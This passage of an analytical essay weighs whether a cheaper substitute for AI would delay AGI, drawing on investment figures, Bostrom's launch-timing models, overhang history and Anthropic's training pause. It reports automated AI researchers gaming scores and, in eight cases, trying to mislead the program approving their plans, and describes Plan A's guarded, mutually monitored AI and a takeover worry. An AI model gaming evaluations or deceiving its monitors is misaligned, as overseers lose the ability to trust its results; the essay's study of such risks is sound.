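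Spending responds less when a company is also defending an existing business. If losing the race would cost each company a business worth L, both spend (V + L)/4. When V and L are equal, halving V cuts spending by only a quarter. Google may be protecting its search business from other companies' AI. According to Finance.ua, its managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising money as ordinary search links, yet the company plans to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Its cloud customers are another reason to invest. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as "hot".

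Governments also want AI for military reasons. The United States bans sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, which suggests that it wants to stay ahead, not just to have useful AI. But nearly all the money in the first table is private, so rivalry between states would matter most if a substitute drove away private investment and a government decided to replace it.

A company may also slow down despite the fear of falling behind. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express, although a delay could have helped its rivals.

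### AI as a research worker

Laboratories also use AI to develop better AI, and they won't stop just because analysts elsewhere have become cheaper. In Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, using AI this way is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A substitute could still make the resulting model less profitable to sell, but it wouldn't make AI less useful for building that model.

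If AI's help were strong enough, progress might no longer depend on growing investment at all. Cunningham and colleagues ask when better AI would speed up AI research so much that capabilities kept accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens in their basic model if

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

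The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability by Epoch AI's index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To satisfy the condition, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

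They estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. At 9% a point, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds only about 48% to research effort, so the acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

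Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain from each new point has probably been rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for AI coding help had grown 100-fold in six months. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they stress that their inputs are very uncertain and that a shortage of chips for experiments could weaken the effect.

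The calculation leaves out the money that better models bring in, which pays for more chips and so for still better models. A substitute would weaken this cycle. While AI's help remains below the threshold, progress will slow if the numbers of people and chips stop growing, so investors still have a large influence on when AGI arrives. Less money for chips would also mean weaker models, which would help researchers less. Above the threshold, a substitute that only reduced the money for chips and staff would have much less effect.

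### If investors lose patience

Because AI spending depends on outside money, it could also be quite sensitive to disappointing sales. In October 2026 OpenAI reportedly told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's plan, according to unnamed people quoted by Hindustan Times. They mostly blamed GPT-6.2, a new model that impressed users less than its predecessor. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports the same slowdown. Customers apparently responded within weeks to a product that was less useful than they had hoped.

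OpenAI had already found it harder to raise money. After reports that it was seeking up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, it raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The news of flat sales came later, so the falling stock market may have been the main reason OpenAI raised less. In the same month Anthropic raised more than $107 billion, selling more shares than planned at a higher price than expected. Investors seem to have preferred the stronger company instead of giving up on AI, much as drug companies moved to other illnesses when generics took their markets.

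OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion at the end of the third quarter, enough to cover losses at that quarter's rate for about three years. But it has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly four times its present revenue each year. If its yearly costs tripled from $84 billion to about $250 billion while revenue stayed at $50 billion, it would need another $200 billion that year. Anthropic has agreements worth up to $807 billion over ten years, according to a New York Times count cited by The Indian Express, although some are conditional.

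The large technology companies depend less on outside money. Bank of America estimates that the biggest data-centre operators could invest $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. If nobody lent them the difference, they could still spend about $1,000 billion, more than in 2026. By the earlier delay formula, a permanent cut of that size, about 14%, would delay AGI by about two months if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year.

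That calculation assumes that the companies' other income holds up, although some of it comes from AI laboratories. OpenAI is also a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia. If it couldn't pay for the computing it has ordered, its suppliers would have less cash just when lenders were becoming more cautious. Spending could then grow more slowly for years, which would delay AGI much more than a single cut. A substitute could start this by taking enough of AI's customers to leave sales well short of what investors had expected, even if it took fewer than half of them.

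## What a delay is worth: models of when to launch

By the earlier formula, a substitute that cut AI's payoff by 44% would delay AGI by about 4.4 months. Whether the delay would make anyone safer depends on how fast the danger from AGI is falling and what else could go wrong in the meantime.

### When waiting helps

Let P be the transition risk if people launched AGI today, and suppose that safety work lowers it continuously at a rate of s a year. Let h be the yearly background risk, and suppose that a safely launched AGI would end it. If people wait t years, the chance that humanity survives both dangers is

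S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − P × e^(−st))

Differentiating this shows that waiting a little longer raises the chance of survival as long as

sP / (1 − P) > h

where P is now the transition risk at that moment. The left side is the yearly growth in the chance of a safe launch, as a proportion of that chance. The right side is the yearly risk of never reaching the launch. According to Bostrom's survey of earlier work, Binder (2021) used a minimal model of this kind.

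If transition risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and background risk is 0.1% a year, the left side is 2.5%, 25 times the right side. Over a delay of 4.4 months, the fall in transition risk adds about 0.7 of a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, and background risk subtracts about 0.03 of a point, so the chance rises from 80% to 80.7%.

If s is zero, the left side is also zero, so the delay loses 0.03 of a point and gains nothing. This is true however dangerous AGI is, because a 90% risk next year is no better than a 90% risk today. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else. Under the condition above, this conclusion is right only if the danger from AI also falls with time.

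If P does keep falling, the best time to launch is when it reaches h/(s + h). In the example, P would take 30 years to reach that level, about 1%, and humanity's chance of survival would then be 96%. A delay of 4.4 months is a small part of those 30 years.

By contrast, an older essay, *Differential technological development some early thinking*, put the answers from a 2008 survey of conference participants into a simple model and found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's exposure to the worst risks. This is possible if background risk is high or safety improves slowly. For instance, if the transition risk is 5% and falls at 10% a year, background risk would have to exceed 0.5% a year, or about 40% over a century, for speeding up to reduce total risk.

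### Counting only people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom instead considers how long people now alive can expect to live. He calls this the person-affecting perspective. The impersonal perspective also counts everyone who might be born later, and he left it for future work.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age a little over 30. With it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

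(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%. The threshold depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33%.

When people can also choose to wait, the calculation resembles the earlier one, but h becomes the chance that an individual dies in a given year. With 40 years left on average, Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, which is 25 times the background risk in the example. His formula for the best delay is

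t = (1/r) × ln[P(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table shows part of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
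|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the deaths that occur during the wait outweigh the reduction in risk. At 90% a year, waiting is well worth it, but most of the risk is gone in less than two years. The longest delays are justified at rates in between, when each year of waiting reduces the risk somewhat and bringing it down takes many years.

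The best delay also depends on what people want. For the 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, it is 8.1 months. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, it rises to 2.6 years, because distant centuries lose much of their value while an early death still counts almost in full. If life after AGI is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If people are also risk-averse, and value an extra year less when they already expect many, the best delay is 1.1 years.

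These differences are smaller than they look. In this example, Bostrom's basic formula gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years for an immediate launch, and waiting the ideal 8.1 months adds less than one year.

People of different ages would also disagree. In the same example, someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about four years, and someone with ten years left should prefer an immediate launch. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that prioritises the worst off would favour an earlier date.

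### Why the pause should come last

Safety work probably progresses faster at some stages than at others. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and they don't know which results will carry over. Once developers have a system ready to launch, researchers can test it, change it, and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

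In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI becomes available in ten years, and until then risk falls by 5% a year. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. The best pause after AGI becomes available is 3.6 months if the risk of launching today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Many of his other scenarios give the same two answers, because those are the points where he assumed progress would slow down. The results therefore support a short pause at the end only to the extent that his assumptions about progress are right.

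On those assumptions, the effect of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. If the transition risk is 20%, a 4.4-month delay in the early period, when risk falls by 5% a year, would reduce it by about 0.4 percentage points. The same delay just after AGI became available would reduce it by about 6.3 points.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the early period. In the scenario above, if the risk today is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to skip the ten years, get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A substitute for AI instead makes AGI take longer to arrive and does nothing to extend the pause afterwards.

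A pause at the end could also depend on test results. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, but people are still better off on average because the system launches earlier.

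Of the ways a pause could come about, Bostrom is least troubled by the leading developer using up some of its lead, since that requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the present lead is only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, and an international agreement could extend it worldwide, but he fears that either might become permanent. A moratorium could also push the work into military projects or less cooperative countries, and enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerously powerful system of control.

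A substitute for AI would avoid most of these problems because it needs no enforcement. It also couldn't become a permanent ban by accident, since anyone who still wanted AGI could build it.

### What the person-affecting view leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper for counting only people alive today, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations a central concern. He also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that the paper doesn't discuss consent.

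Bostrom expects some preferences about other people to roughly cancel out, because an old man might accept a later launch for his grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This doesn't answer Häggström's concern for people not yet born. A forum post summarising the paper, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, makes a similar point about how much people care whether the human species continues. It also criticises the paper for ignoring outcomes worse than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship.

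One reader online restated the 97% threshold as an offer to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average lifespan is the same, but almost everyone would refuse. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to start again. Bostrom replied that the threshold shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models add some of what it leaves out.

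Bostrom also told critics that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, worth studying separately but not correct on its own. He thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Häggström anticipates this kind of defence and rejects it. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, and thinks policymakers may take it literally. The paper states that it supports no particular policy, but its comparison with surgery is much easier to remember than that qualification.

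Even a modest concern for future generations makes a much longer delay acceptable. The reader who restated the 97% threshold also suggested letting people give up 10% of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula then allows a delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The risk at launch would be about 6%, compared with nearly 19% after the shorter wait. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

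The delay can be much longer on a fully impersonal view. Bostrom summarizes his 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. In the first example in this section, the delay is 30 years because humanity's yearly risk of extinction is much lower than an individual's yearly risk of death.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that nobody can predict a policy's effects over such long periods. Most people would refuse to accept terrible losses now for benefits calculated over the next billion years. This is a good objection to claims about what the distant future will contain, but the case for waiting has to assume only that a future in which we survive is better than extinction. It also needs estimates of s and h, and a plan to wait 30 years assumes that safety will keep improving for decades.

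### Growth and the dangerous period

In the models so far, background risk is constant and a delay doesn't affect it. Aschenbrenner (2020), as Bostrom summarises him, argues that economic growth changes it. He places humanity in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, another television matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth could therefore improve the chance of long-run survival even if it raised the risk for a while. For example, a 1% risk of extinction each year for 50 years comes to about 40% in total. If faster growth raised the yearly risk to 1.5% but ended the danger in 25 years, the total would be about 31%.

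If AI provides much of that growth, delaying it could prolong the danger. The effect of a substitute for AI would depend on how much it contributed to growth. Millions of unusually able people might make the world richer and help protect it, so they could shorten the dangerous period while delaying AGI. A substitute that did the same work as AI but added nothing to growth would have no such benefit.

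Jones (2024) considers an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs. As Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, society decides in advance how long to run the AI, and growth stops when it is switched off. If the AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone, poor people might accept the risk, but rich people gain little from another 10% and have just as much life to lose. How long society should run the AI depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If the AI also lowers death rates, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk.

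In this model, waiting doesn't make the AI safer, so a delay would only postpone both the growth and the danger. Substitutes could still help, because people with another source of growth would have less reason to keep a dangerous AI running.

### A delay of a few months

The table below applies both standards to a delay of 4.4 months. The first column of results uses a background risk of 0.1% a year. The second uses Bostrom's 2.5% death rate and his life expectancies, and assumes that risk falls continuously at the rate shown.

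The last column replaces the 2.5% with the present death rate. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.78% of the world's eight billion people each year. His model spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining lives, but most people die old, so it overstates the number who would die during a short delay by roughly a factor of three.

| Transition risk today and yearly rate of fall | Humanity's chance of survival | Life expectancy, 2.5% death rate | Life expectancy, 0.78% death rate |
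|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, no fall | −0.03 points | −9.9 years | −2.8 years |
| 5%, falling at 10% | +0.15 points | −9.3 years | −0.9 years |
| 20%, falling at 10% | +0.7 points | +0.1 years | +7.2 years |
| 50%, falling at 10% | +1.8 points | +18.9 years | +23.5 years |

A short delay is therefore easier to justify than it appears from Bostrom's table, even for people who care only about those now alive. But no entry is large, and the changes in life expectancy are less than 1% except when transition risk is 50%. In the first row, the delay does harm by both standards.

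The 10% rate may also be too high for a delay caused by lower investment. It assumes that safety researchers keep working at full speed while AI development slows. If the same fall in investment cut their budgets, or if they could learn only from new and more capable models, part of their work would be delayed too. In the extreme case, AGI would arrive 4.4 months later with the same risk as without the delay, as in the first row.

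Some substitutes could lengthen the best delay by keeping people alive. In Bostrom's formula, if better medicine halved the death rate before AGI, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from 8.1 months to 6.6 years. Even expecting such medicine soon could lengthen the best delay. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for AGI at a smaller risk of dying than ten years of waiting carries now. Smarter scientists or narrow medical software might do more for safety by lengthening the best delay than by reducing anyone's profits, if the people who decide when to launch took the change into account.

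A substitute might also make a pause at the end cheaper for the developer. In the contract-checking example, a developer who earns $25 on each contract loses less by stopping for a month than one who earns $45. On Bostrom's assumptions, a one-month pause just after AGI became available would reduce a 20% risk by about 1.9 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from the whole 4.4-month delay in the table. But a developer who stops also risks losing its lead to a rival, and the substitute removes only part of what the developer would lose by stopping.

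## Does waiting help in practice?

A developer that pauses with a finished system can spend the time testing it. But if a substitute for AI delays AGI before such a system exists, nobody has to use the extra months for safety, and chips and algorithms keep improving. Some developers may also slow down much more than others.

### What piles up while developers wait

The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Grace's essay on slowing down AI that delay would make it easier for a later misaligned AI to take over. Hardware and algorithms would both have improved by then, leaving more unused capacity for such a system. He compared this to the saying that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months.

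Suppose governments ban training larger models for two years, but companies keep buying chips to run existing models. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter still grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 6.25 times as large when the ban ends. Developers could then skip the intermediate models and train one as large as they would have reached without the ban. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger's 2023 article for AI Impacts, explains why this might be worse than steady progress. Safety researchers would have less time with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to each new level of ability.

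A substitute for AI would leave much less unused hardware, because developers who expect to earn less buy fewer chips. In the contract-checking example, investment falls by 44% and then grows at its old rate from the lower level. No stock of unused chips builds up, so there is no reason to expect AI to jump ahead while the substitute stays on the market. If the substitute disappeared, perhaps because the analysts' mistakes proved expensive, developers would first have to order the chips they hadn't bought, and new chip factories take about two years to build. Those chips would be better than the ones available before the delay, but perhaps not by as much as usual. Heninger points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, so weaker demand from AI companies should slow the improvement of both.

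Part of Shah's worry would remain, since algorithms can improve without new factories. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 49% more computing, the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls by about 42% in 4.4 months. More groups could then afford to build AGI soon after the leading developer did. The fall would probably be smaller if lower investment caused the delay, because it would also slow the work on chips and algorithms.

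### Other technologies after a pause

To see how often an overhang happens, Heninger searched two collections of data on technological progress, one with 135 entries and the other with 21 case studies, which together contained several hundred graphs. He looked for cases where something external interrupted a steady trend and progress then quickly returned to the trend because inputs had improved. Only one graph, of the land speed record, had both an external interruption and faster growth afterwards.

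The land speed record had been rising until 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress didn't resume until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft. The record rose very quickly for two years, but didn't quite catch up with the old trend, and then progress stopped again.

Record-breaking cars used almost none of the world's jet engines, so a pause in building the cars did not slow the development of jet engines. AI accounts for much of the demand for its own main input, so a pause in AI could slow progress on that input too. Heninger adds that these cars never attracted much money. With more at stake, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier, and the speed record would have risen more smoothly.

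Other possible cases didn't fit. Progress in optical cables stalled and then fully caught up with its old trend, but only because the next design needed three changes at once, while most earlier designs had needed one. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, although Heninger couldn't find the prices. The comments under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum copy of the article, discuss the American navy between the world wars as another possible case. The other great powers' navies showed no such pattern, and a navy's size probably depends more on international tension than on technology.

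The search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. A fair test needs a technology that people stopped for outside reasons and later released completely, while its inputs kept improving, and there have been very few of those. Heninger gives this scarcity as one reason for the lack of examples, since governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. For example, the National Academy of Sciences halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Biologists resumed them under strict guidelines after the 1975 Asilomar conference, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and researchers, and the researchers are slower to return.

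Heninger concludes that an overhang in AI is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation. He thinks progress would more likely resume at its old rate or more slowly. Machine translation fits that view, since faster computers did little for it in the first ten years after 1966. But unlike cars and cables, a capable AI model can help build the next one, so AI could still turn out differently.

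### Safety work that needs better models

Some safety work has to wait for more capable models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is an example. It studied whether AI systems could find ways to correct faults in other AI systems. The ten faults included deception, agreeing with a user who is wrong, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

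For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy searched the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. It then had about 30 minutes on a single chip to train a small open model. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the copies could read about each other's attempts before trying again. The score on each test was

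share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also held back one test for each fault and never mentioned it to the AI researchers.

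The leading method beat the untrained model on the held-back test for all ten faults. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the AI found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the AI, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

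The work was also cheap. Running one AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they used to train the models. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so $960 would pay one of them for less than a day's work.

In a further test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had brought the early version to 65% in a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, although the early version had already received some alignment training from Anthropic.

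If safety work can go this fast, even a short delay might leave time for a lot of it. The 4.4 months in the contract example would fit about 67 of these 48-hour searches in a row. But the searches required Opus 4.8. If a substitute had delayed that model by 4.4 months, it would have delayed these particular fixes by the same amount, and nobody would have been further ahead when AGI arrived.

### Safety work that needs years

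Chen and colleagues, two of whom have positions at Anthropic, acknowledge that the method works only for faults that somebody has already noticed and built a test for. Some faults may be too new or too rare to have a test. Others may appear only after an AI system has worked by itself for days, so an experiment on them takes much longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where developers get quicker feedback.

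They also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases the AI reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. They warn that a system that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage. Bowkis and colleagues, whom they cite, argue that automated researchers are most dangerous on questions where people can't reliably judge the answers, because errors would go unnoticed.

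Benson-Tilsen thinks the decisive alignment problems are of this kind. If he is right, quick experiments on today's models can't replace years of thought. Chen and colleagues' results don't contradict him, because all the problems they studied came with a score.

Laws and institutions also need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. AI models, he writes, took only four years to go from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.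 METR's researchers thought that help from AI itself was much of the reason. At that pace, if a law took two years to pass, AI would progress as much in that time as it used to in four years.

Parliaments and courts don't need better models to do their work, so a delay gives them more time to prepare for a given level of AI. Safety as a whole probably depends on both time and better models. If each accounted for half of safety progress, a delay of 4.4 months would reduce a 20% transition risk by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if time accounted for all of it.

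### Whose work slows down

Shah shared Scott Alexander's worry that attempts to slow AI would hold back the most careful developers more than others. For example, the public might demand limits on computing power for companies that say they are building AGI. Those limits would apply to companies with AGI safety teams but not to companies that dismiss the danger and describe their products as powerful tools.

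How much a substitute would affect a company depends on how the company earns its money. Anthropic's revenue comes from selling its models, while Google also earns money from advertising. The same fall in the payoff from AI should slow Anthropic more, though the tens of billions of dollars it has raised from investors would soften the effect for a while. Anthropic also postponed its next model for safety reasons in November 2026. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's announcement. Releasing models quickly doesn't prove that Google is careless, and two companies are too few to show a pattern. But if the companies most willing to wait also depend most on selling models, a substitute would slow the most cautious developers more than the rest.

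Governments that want AI for military purposes would probably respond even less to lost sales. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A substitute that delayed only the Americans by 4.4 months would use up between a third and three quarters of a lead of that size. A substitute on sale everywhere would reduce the payoff to Chinese companies too, but their government could make up the difference if it wanted the technology badly enough.

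Lower sales could also shrink a company's safety work. Suppose a developer now spends $100 million a year on safety, AGI is three years away, and all the developer's budgets grow fivefold a year. It would spend about $7.70 billion on safety before AGI. If a substitute cut every budget by 44%, AGI would arrive 4.4 months later, and the developer would have spent $7.73 billion on safety by then, almost the same amount. If it protected the safety budget from the cut, the total would be $13.9 billion. Real safety budgets may not grow that fast, so protecting them may gain less. Still, the calculation suggests that a lower payoff would improve safety much more if somebody outside the company paid for safety research.

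A company that loses half its customers will also receive fewer reports of strange behaviour, so it will have less material for building the tests that automated researchers need. A university safety team could take over some of the research but would have trouble replacing what the company learns from its users.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is a small example of what a developer does with extra time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if the company hadn't made enough progress by January.

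UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the time. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were moving too. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers so that the models are harder to steal. It has dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. According to Freedom Bunker, it also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

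Engineers already know how to do much of this work and can finish most of it in weeks or months. It should make the next model harder to steal or misuse. It is hard to say whether the work will also improve the model's alignment, because Anthropic has not trained the model yet. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all. The company is thus building up a modest overhang of ideas to use in January.

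Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how carefully people build and govern it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems. But he thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, and that by racing towards it the company encourages others to race. His view implies that six weeks of good engineering would not address the main problem, though Amodei's implies they would be worthwhile.

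If transition risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting six weeks reduces it by only about 0.2 of a percentage point. A substitute might provide a delay of 4.4 months, about three times as long. But Anthropic also moved people from capability research to safety, which should speed up safety work. A company that has lost customers to a substitute has no particular reason to do the same, and might well move people from safety to capability research to build a product that the substitute can't match.

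The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, though other news may have contributed. Shareholders who expect AI to be enormously profitable can easily wait six weeks. They would presumably be less happy with a lower payoff from AI, even if it led to the same delay.

### A few months at a time, or ten years

Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. In September he asked the industry to slow down enough for safety measures to catch up. In November he proposed laws that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved correspondingly. The laws would also give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

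Amodei is most concerned about AI systems that build their own successors. Anthropic already does not use any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models during its first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it, according to Freedom Bunker. If a developer produced a new model every six months and could make no progress on the next one during the wait, 14 days would lengthen each cycle by about 8%, and 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue working. But the wait would begin when researchers had a new model to study, whereas a substitute would cause delay whether or not they had one.

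Other objections concern who would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't mention aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep competitors out. OpenAI's leaders were more sympathetic. UA.News reports that within hours they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

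The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a far longer delay. In July 2026, its *AI 2040* introduced Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Kokotajlo argues in Axios' *First look* that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

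Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would control the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. These systems might not be fully trustworthy, so people would keep them in guarded data centres, have AI from other companies and countries watch them, and test the defences constantly. Meanwhile, governments and the public would decide what values later systems should have. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the plan, add that the decade is also meant to spread power over the technology widely and keep the process reversible.

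The plan would therefore give researchers both more time and better models. It also includes a pause near the end, when Bostrom thinks a pause is most valuable. If a 20% transition risk falls by 10% a year, it will be about 7% after ten years. No realistic fall in the payoff to AI could delay AI by ten years, because with inputs growing fivefold a year, investment would have to drop to about a ten-millionth of what it would have been.

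| | Length of delay | What stops | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Security, monitoring and alignment |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60–90 days for each new frontier model | Using that model to build its successor | Studying the model |
| Plan A | About ten years | AI above a limit that rises in steps | Alignment research by very able AI, and political decisions |
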